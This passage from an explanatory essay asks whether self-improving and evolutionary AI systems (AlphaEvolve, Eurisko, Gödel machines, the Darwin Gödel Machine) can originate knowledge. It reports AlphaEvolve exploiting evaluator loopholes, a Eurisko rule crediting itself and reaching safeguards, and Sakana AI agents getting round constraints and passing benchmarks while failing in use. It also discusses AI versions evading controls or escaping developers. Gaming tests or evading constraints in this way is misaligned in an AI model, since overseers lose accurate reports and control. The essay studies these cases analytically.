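AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. The operation ran 23% faster on average than it had under the rule designed by experts, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two results are stronger evidence of superior performance than NASA's antenna, because AlphaEvolve outperformed rules that Google's engineers had every reason to improve. Some of its designs were also unforeseen. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips.

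Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Davis complained that DeepMind had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, which made the results hard to judge. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues answered this complaint by reporting all 67 problems they tried. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

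One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The problem is to build one from as few points as possible, here in a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The two largest terms are the same as in the best earlier construction, so the improvement is only in what remains. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form that a computer could check.

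AlphaEvolve's construction in four dimensions matched a published one everywhere outside a single three-dimensional slice, and resembled it inside the slice. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, and they took the match as an impressive sign that it could find deep structure. However, that paper or related work might have been in the language model's training data, so this case is weaker evidence of originality than the 48-multiplication method.

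### How much does evolution add?

Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing parts one at a time and comparing the results on two tasks, the search for faster matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. The kissing number problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The full system had raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

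AlphaEvolve's results depend on more than its language model. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, could not build on earlier successes, and did markedly worse on both tasks. A version whose prompts gave no background on the problem also did markedly worse on both. On the matrix task, results were also worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model or could change only one part of the program.

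A simpler method might still do as well as AlphaEvolve. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two such methods on nine of the problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, so they compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem.

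Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows results for four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
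| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

These results suggest that choosing parents by their scores adds little on many problems, at least with a small budget. They don't show that evolution adds nothing to AlphaEvolve, which probably had far more money and expert advice behind each result. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. All three cheap methods fell furthest short on the kissing number problem, where AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. A search has more to gain from keeping its best answers when it must improve an already excellent one many times.

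How people set up a problem can matter more than which search they use. AlphaEvolve had improved the record on the uncertainty inequality, a problem from mathematical analysis, only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numbers in the program. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines of code were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share usually grew as the run went on.

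Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard optimiser adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the full run's best score. A simpler tool could therefore have done much of the work of the later evolution. These runs are poor evidence of unending novelty, although each lasted only 100 steps and none used AlphaEvolve.

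### What people still supply

People choose AlphaEvolve's problems and write the evaluation function, so its aims come from them, just as Arthur Samuel's program got its aim of winning from him. They also have to write the evaluator carefully. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes, as GenProg did with the empty list. For example, it did so when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points.

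Georgiev and colleagues took up to a few hours on average to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with advice from an expert in the problem than from a non-expert. In one experiment, they asked it for a Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya set, in a grid with q points along each side, again using as few points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q of the grid's q² points. They then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is many more when q is large, and it eventually found several such sets. The hint gave AlphaEvolve human knowledge about the size of the answer,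 but not about how to build it.

ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designs components of AI models, relies explicitly on human knowledge. In every round, it consults a "cognition base" of ideas and warnings from human research. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used the system to look for better versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to one another. They filled the cognition base with about 150 entries from 100 papers. In 1,773 rounds, ASI-Evolve found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, a strong human design. In larger tests, the best of them beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a recent human improvement.

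Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from.

| Source of the design | All designs | The 105 that beat DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition base | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Neither ("novel") | 10.1% | 6.6% |

By these figures, about 7% of the designs based on earlier experiments succeeded, compared with about 4% of the novel ones. Only about seven novel designs succeeded, so the difference could be chance. The categories also don't separate human ideas from machine ideas, because the earlier experiments built partly on the cognition base, and a "novel" design could have come from something the language model learned in training.

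Xu Weixian, the lead developer of ASI-Evolve, described it as a collaborative system that explores quickly in a direction people have chosen. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes an interview in which he said that his team did not pursue "blind evolution" and that "core ideas are always proposed by humans". His account is credible partly because developers usually have more to gain from exaggerating a system's independence. But it describes how his team used ASI-Evolve and does not show that every such system must work that way.

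### Is recombined knowledge new?

Sceptics can now make a stronger version of Samuel's argument that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Adrian Thompson's genetic algorithm had no knowledge of electronic engineering to draw on, but AlphaEvolve's language models have learned from a vast number of programs and papers. People had already invented many of the techniques in its edits, such as AdamW. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the edits most likely to raise a score were those that brought in existing software libraries, which people had mostly written, although their automatic labelling was least reliable for this kind of edit. Georgiev and colleagues themselves say that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics". In their view, people had missed these constructions because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes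 a lot of time and effort.

The opposing argument is that a result is new if nobody had found it before, even if its parts are familiar. The training data could not have contained a 48-multiplication method of this kind, because nobody had found one. If using familiar parts ruled out originality, Strassen's method would not be original either, since it uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, as Alan Turing's reply about teaching implies.

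The matrix method differs from random noise, which is also new, because it solved a problem that people had tried and failed to solve. That success depended on the evaluation function as well as the language model. The function tested each program, and the search used its scores to identify which suggestions worked. These scores were not in the training data either. A search can therefore start from human ideas and still produce knowledge about how they behave in combination.

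Kolmogorov complexity does not help settle the dispute, because the program now includes a very large language model. A list of 48 multiplications is tiny by comparison and would stay within the limit even if the model had contained no hint of it.

A more useful question is whose knowledge the result has to exceed. DeepMind's engineers did not know the 48-multiplication method, so by the standard that applies to Thompson's circuit, the output contained knowledge that its designers lacked. A stricter standard would count everyone whose writing went into the training data as a designer. The method meets this standard too, because none of those people knew it. They did know most of the techniques in the program that found it, so the sceptic is right about those techniques but not about the method.

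In judging whether a machine has originated something, the size of the step matters more than whether the parts were familiar. Some people count only a new idea as origination and see a new combination as just a product of hard work. That distinction is reasonable but difficult to apply, because Holland thought that good solutions came from combining good parts, and many admired human inventions also join things that people already knew. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set was a small step from a published construction, whereas its Nikodym results prompted a larger one. Its first Nikodym construction in three dimensions was too complicated to analyse easily, but people had the insight to simplify the approach and found a better construction that beat the previous record.

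### A result from outside evolutionary search

Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". This was a fair assessment of one system in 2025, but other kinds of AI systems have since gone much further. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's internal Astra model that resolve or advance longstanding problems. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. These are infinite algebraic structures whose existence nobody had been able to show.

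A result from November 2026 is more useful here because its authors say how they arrived at the ideas. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) presents algorithms that approximate a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost. A company that wants to join a group of towns by cable, and knows the cost of every possible connection, needs to find such a tree. The algorithms divide the work among many machines, which exchange data in a fixed number of rounds however large the network is. The researchers developed the ideas behind two of their theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and checked for themselves that everything in the paper was correct and original.

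Xu said that people always proposed the core ideas for ASI-Evolve, but the AI helped develop them. That makes credit harder to assign, because when an idea takes shape over many exchanges, even the people involved may not know whether they or the AI originated it.

The AI's contributions may also have drawn on earlier human work. Decades of published research on spanning trees were available to the model's developers, and finding out how much the model took from it would require a test that withholds that research. The result also does not support genetic algorithms in particular, because the ideas came from discussion, not from an evolutionary search.

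## Can a program that rewrites itself keep improving?

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models that it runs on. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. People who expect much more from the process argue that each improvement will help the system find the next one sooner, so the gains will compound.

How far a program can improve by rewriting itself depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose its first round of changes adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total will never exceed 20 points, however long the program runs. If each round instead adds 10% more than the one before, the 50th round alone will add more than 1,000 points. Both programs keep improving, but only the second comes close to the kind of improvement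 enthusiasts envision.

### How AM found the prime numbers and then stalled

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It began with ideas from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, rules of thumb for varying a concept and judging whether the result was worth keeping. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM got from sets to number theory.

1. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and generalised it into a test for whether they were the same length.
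2. One heuristic then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. It replaced every item with the letter T, so a list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers".
3. Other heuristics used the lists to define addition, multiplication and factorisation.
4. AM found that some factorisations, but not most, were pairs. It made these a concept of their own and looked at which numbers had them, which led it to the primes.
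5. It restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

In *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short programs in Lisp, the language he had written it in, rather than working its way up through mathematics. For example, AM stored the concept of a set of sets as a two-line test that checks whether an object is a set and whether everything in it is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives another two-line test for a sensible concept. John McCarthy had designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp test often produced good mathematics. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) then asked where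 the meaning of such a program's concepts resides.

The diagnosis gives the sceptic a good argument, because some of AM's mathematical knowledge was already in its encoding. But neither McCarthy nor Lenat had written a definition of primes into it, and Lenat did not realise at first how much the language was helping him.

The same diagnosis explains why AM stopped finding useful concepts. As it built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to long programs rarely produce anything useful. Haase gave another reason. The heuristic that had turned lists into numbers worked only once, because it recognised only a few simple properties of lists and its output had none of the structure it needed. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its results as input for further discoveries, or it will get stuck at one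 level.

These explanations are compatible, but neither has been tested much. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers had not done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so Lenat built a successor, Eurisko, whose heuristics could also modify one another. At first the results were terrible, because some heuristics contained pages of Lisp and random changes almost always broke them. Lenat then divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear. Eurisko also added new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

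Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than 100 pages, and nobody connected with Eurisko had ever played. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and kept the winners, much as a genetic algorithm would. It also turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into heuristics that guided later alterations. One heuristic was that the right choice is almost always close to an extreme, but not at it. The finished fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

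Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The heuristics that guided mutation resemble recursive self-improvement. Lenat saw the same effect when Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals. With random mutations the animals hardly progressed, but they improved quickly once heuristics linked changes that worked well together, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat. However, Lenat also helped improve the heuristics. About every 12 hours of running time, he deleted those he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

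When Eurisko changed its own workings, the results were often odd. One new heuristic quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any of the program's code, including any safeguard, Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code out of their reach. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics, and because it was machine-made itself, it was one of the first deleted. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled what it worked on next, but its attempts always produced bugs.

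Selection explains the self-crediting rule, as it explains Ofria's digital organisms, but the rule is still a warning about any program that can access the system that evaluates it.

Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because people had already explored those subjects so thoroughly. By 1985 he had concluded that learning programs would not scale up without a large store of knowledge about the real world. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the source code turned up in a public archive, where a password had protected it until Lenat's death, and that someone has run Eurisko again with almost no changes.

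### The Gödel machine

Lenat's programs kept changes that seemed to work. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves had inspired it.

A Gödel machine starts with some ordinary method for solving problems and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal, which is usually to collect as much reward as possible during its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

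E[future reward | rewrite now] > E[future reward | carry on unchanged]

E stands for expected value. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that such a machine cannot get stuck on a minor hill, as a genetic algorithm can, because carrying on unchanged includes continuing to search. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would raise its expected reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would lead it to one worth 150, even after accounting for the extra time. Carrying on is then worth 150, so the statement that making the first rewrite is better than carrying on is false, and no consistent set of axioms that describes the situation correctly can prove it. Any rewrite the machine does make is therefore the best one available, given its axioms and its way of searching.

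A Gödel machine may replace its own goal, but only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old goal. The machine also doesn't have to become more intelligent. If pressing one lever forever brings the greatest reward, it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, and press the lever.

The difficulty is finding proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some changes that would help. Time is a more immediate problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries proof-writing programs in an order that favours short ones. If the language has ten instructions and the program that finds the needed proof is 20 instructions long, the search takes roughly 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor, though huge,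 stays the same as the proofs get harder. The machine might speed up its searcher, but it would need a proof for that change too.

For software built on language models, even writing the axioms seems out of reach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, and it may make the model perform worse.

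The limits on fixed programs, including the Kolmogorov bound, apply equally to a Gödel machine. It can rewrite all its software, but that software is part of the machine's state, and the hardware always follows the same rule for getting from each state to the next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model run commands and edit files in order to complete a programming task. An agent is itself a collection of code, so editing it is another programming task. The DGM begins with one simple agent and repeats this cycle:

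1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores improve an agent's chances and having many working children reduces them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent receives the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The DGM tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
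5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise, the DGM discards it.

A low score therefore does not remove an agent, unlike in most genetic algorithms. It only makes the agent less likely to have children.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. One would expect a smaller gain after choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks, and it is still large.

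The changes were ones a good engineer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view particular lines and replace individual passages. Later agents made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best. The changes also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with an agent evolved on Polyglot raising the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

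Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not improve the editing. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent that could still edit code replaced the previous one. One bad change then made further progress harder. In the full run, by contrast, two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score, much as a harmful mutation came just before EQU in Avida.

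The experiment with a fixed editor matters more here because it tests whether the improvement was recursive. If editing skill had not improved along with the score, keeping the original editor would not have hurt performance. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues had chosen a task that requires nearly the same skill as self-editing. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result.

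Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent matched the best openly available human-designed agent but not the best commercial ones. It remained unclear whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

### Making more of the loop editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified another limit of the DGM, which is that no agent could alter the hand-written procedure that turned test results into instructions about what to change. The paper's version, DGM-Hyperagents, combines the code that performs the task and the code that proposes changes into one program that can edit both.

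| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools and working methods | editable | editable |
| The procedure that decides what to change | fixed | editable |
| The choice of parents from the archive | fixed | fixed in the main experiments |
| The tests and scoring | fixed | fixed |
| The underlying language model | fixed | fixed |

The extra freedom made little difference on Polyglot, where the score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the agent on tasks other than coding, including predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and writing the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test score from five runs of each method.

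| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The jump from 0 to 0.710 exaggerates what the system learned. An agent that guessed at random would get some accept-or-reject decisions right, and the starting agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. A fairer comparison is with the DGM that people had adapted by hand, but the difference from that was not statistically significant. The result is still useful because the program made adaptations that engineers had otherwise had to make themselves.

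They also tested directly whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task unfamiliar to the improvers. The original improver's median gain was zero. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM also achieved little, but those from DGM-Hyperagents produced much better agents. The evolved improvers had acquired general techniques, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. This is the clearest evidence so far that a program can improve its own ability to improve. However, the test was not demanding. The starting agent again scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so any improver that could fix the format would have looked good beside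 one that could not.

Other successors change different parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by the success of all its descendants, because a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the editing step so that agents learn from several agents' attempts at the same task. Earlier systems usually showed an agent only one of its own failures.

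Scores in this line of work have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that one recent system reached 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The DGM reached 50% and 30.7%, but the difference isn't good evidence of acceleration, because the newer system used a different language model, which people had trained without the self-improving loop. Benchmark percentages are also a poor way to detect acceleration, because they can't go above 100.

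### Has self-improvement begun to accelerate?

In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They found no proof of unrestricted improvement or of improvement that reliably speeds up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say much the same about their own system, although they hope it will contribute to both kinds of improvement.

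The fixed parts of these systems may explain why. A coding agent can make better use of its language model, but it cannot make the model more capable. Once the agent has good tools and methods, it may have little left to gain until someone supplies a better model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that the DGM is limited by its model. They propose letting agents rewrite the model's training code, but did not try this because training a large model takes so much computing. AlphaEvolve did speed up Gemini's training by 1%, which makes a model cheaper to train but not necessarily more capable.

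Self-improvement is also limited by the available tests, because an agent cannot learn whether an edit was good just by editing itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes making better use of past experience from getting new answers, and points out that replaying a stored history adds no independent information. New information has to come from outside, and in the DGM it comes from the benchmark. An agent can run out of tests to pass on a fixed benchmark, just as Avida's organisms ran out of rewarded functions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses.

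Tests can also mislead, which matters more as agents get better at passing them. In 2026 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the DGM, announced a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement. In the announcement, the company admitted that two years of work had produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in actual use, as well as agents that found ways around their constraints. It called these failures the central engineering problem of the field. The admission is credible because it comes from a company promoting the technology, and the failures resemble Eurisko's self-crediting rule. Wen and colleagues also list the quality of feedback and independent checking among the main obstacles.

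The experiments have established a modest form of recursion, in which better agents make better edits for a while, within limits that people set. They don't show that acceleration is impossible. Researchers kept some parts of the programs fixed for reasons of cost, safety and experimental control, and have already made some of those parts editable.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these systems, people decide what counts as better. In a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues consider what might happen if nobody did. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they argue that AI systems are becoming "evolvable", meaning they can be copied with variations and some versions spread more than others.

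The paper contrasts two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, developers choose which versions to copy, as farmers do with crops and livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, no one sets the standard for selection, and versions might spread by being useful, but also by taking resources or evading controls. The DGM clearly fits the breeder scenario, and Avida resembles it because it rewards logic functions. Tierra, which had no fitness function, is a small ecosystem.

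Szathmáry and colleagues think that breeding is less likely to end in catastrophe but is not entirely safe. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a program escape from them, whereas the larger fruit that farmers select for does not help a plant escape. A program also would not need to be cleverer than people in every respect to influence them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

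They also expect artificial evolution to be faster than natural evolution. An animal's genes do not pass on what it has learned, but an AI system's copies can inherit its learned changes directly. Developers can merge parts of different models, and a program that uses a language model can draw on a vast amount of public code without waiting for a lucky mutation.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that designers still direct most of AI's evolution, so it looks more like domestication than competition in the wild. Szathmáry and colleagues reply that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, and that selection then happens at many stages with no single breeder in charge.

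Boudry and Friederich describe the present more accurately. The paper acknowledges that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves, that people still maintain the machines they run on, and that self-improvement has stayed inside controlled test environments. Its evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes mainly from biology and from simulated worlds such as Tierra. But the two scenarios overlap somewhat. When millions of people choose among models for their own reasons, they create a kind of selection that no developer designed, and a model that flatters its users may do well under it.

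The ecosystem scenario is also the most plausible way for a machine to develop something like its own aims. A Gödel machine can adopt a new goal only if doing so serves its current one, and the DGM's agents exist to pass tests that people wrote. In an ecosystem, behaviour that helps a program persist would spread whether or not anyone wanted it. That would not guarantee endless invention, since Tierra had no breeder either and its creatures still stopped producing much that was new. Szathmáry and colleagues accept that open-ended evolution has not yet begun in AI, and attribute this to current policy on how people deploy these systems.

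## Is there novelty or agency that no algorithm can have?

If Szathmáry and colleagues are right about policy, a different policy could start open-ended evolution in AI. Some biologists, philosophers and physicists think nothing could, at least on an ordinary computer. They argue that organisms or human minds can do something that no algorithm can, however long it runs, which would mean that Tierra and Avida were bound to stagnate.

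### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has long argued that nobody can list in advance what evolution might produce. He and two colleagues presented the idea at a conference on genetic and evolutionary computation in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) makes a more ambitious version of the argument, based on affordances, which are uses of one thing to accomplish another. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they made flight possible. Biologists believe that the swim bladder evolved from the lungs of fish, after water got into a lung and the mixture of air and water gave the fish a way to sense buoyancy.

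Kauffman and Roli use the example of a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, on the end of a stick, spear a fish. Nobody in 1265 could have used one to short an electrical connection.

1. Evolution finds new functions by putting existing parts to new uses.
2. The number of uses of any object is indefinite, because some uses depend on things that do not exist yet.
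3. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight cannot infer that its corners would crack a coconut.
4. So nobody can specify the set of an object's uses.
5. A mathematical model or a program has to specify its possibilities in advance.
6. So no model based on set theory can deduce how life will evolve, and no fixed search space contains everything that evolution could produce.

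Kauffman and Roli apply the fourth step even to numbers. Because mathematicians usually build numbers and equations out of sets, Kauffman and Roli conclude that "there are no numbers" where new affordances are emerging. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the claim that mathematics based on set theory cannot deduce the future of the biosphere.

This part of the argument is weak. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, and Kauffman and Roli object that nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But that shows only that people don't know the members. No algorithm can list all the programs that run forever, yet those programs still form a set, and mathematicians prove theorems about it. Nor does a set need a natural order. The axiom of choice implies that every set can be well-ordered, even if nobody can describe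 the order.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) uses a form of set theory designed for incomplete information to describe affordances as relations between an actor, an object and an environment. This doesn't refute Kauffman and Roli, who accept that mathematics can describe existing organisms but deny that it can cover uses that have yet to appear.

A better reply is that a general-purpose encoding can express things nobody has thought of. Kauffman and Roli say that the symbols for future uses do not exist yet, but existing symbols can describe a new use. People in 1265 had no word for a short circuit, but they had enough letters to spell out a description of one, and a program that prints every string would eventually print it. Kauffman and Roli themselves calculate that there are about 10^260 possible proteins of 200 amino acids, far more than the universe could ever make. These proteins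 form a fixed search space that anyone can define in a sentence, even though nobody can define in advance everything the proteins might do.

The argument is therefore stronger against a fixed fitness function than against a fixed search space. A description of a short circuit would have been useless in 1265 because nobody could have tested it. Something has to select a new use when it appears, and in nature survival does this without a list of possible uses. Kauffman himself pointed out in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that if a molecular "screwdriver" in a cell happens to gain a use that improves the cell's fitness, selection will probably preserve it.

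A program can benefit in the same way if its candidates have physical bodies. Nobody had listed radio reception among the uses of Layzell's transistors. Adrian Thompson fixed the set of 10^542 possible settings for his chip before the run began, yet one of them exploited a property of silicon that he could not have described. The physical chip expanded what the candidates could do without adding any genotypes. Kauffman and Roli's conclusion is much more plausible for a closed simulation, where candidates have no physical properties to exploit.

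They have also described this impossibility in two different ways. They consider the objection that an intellect like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which knows the position of every particle, could calculate the whole future of life, and they reply that "we are clearly referring to human impossibility". If so, they have found a limit on forecasting, but an algorithm can produce results without forecasting them. In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, however, they answered a reviewer's question by calling the obstacle "ontological", meaning that it lies in reality rather than in human knowledge.

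The screwdriver example supports only the weaker claim. For the stronger one, Kauffman and Roli argue that in living things the whole explains the parts. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept animals alive, and a list of particle positions doesn't include that reason. This is a good explanation of why hearts exist, but it doesn't show that a complete simulation of the particles would fail to produce them.

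### Organisms that build themselves

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that programs cannot exploit new affordances because they do not want anything. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops this argument and proposes "algorithmic mimicry" as a more honest name for AI.

Both papers start from how a cell works. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the cell's interior, which membranes and molecular pumps regulate. The cell builds those membranes and pumps from the same proteins and fats. Each part depends on the others, and together they keep rebuilding the whole. Biologists call such a system autopoietic, or self-making.

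1. An organism continually builds and repairs itself, and it dies if it stops.
2. It therefore has a goal of its own, staying alive, and things can be good or bad for it.
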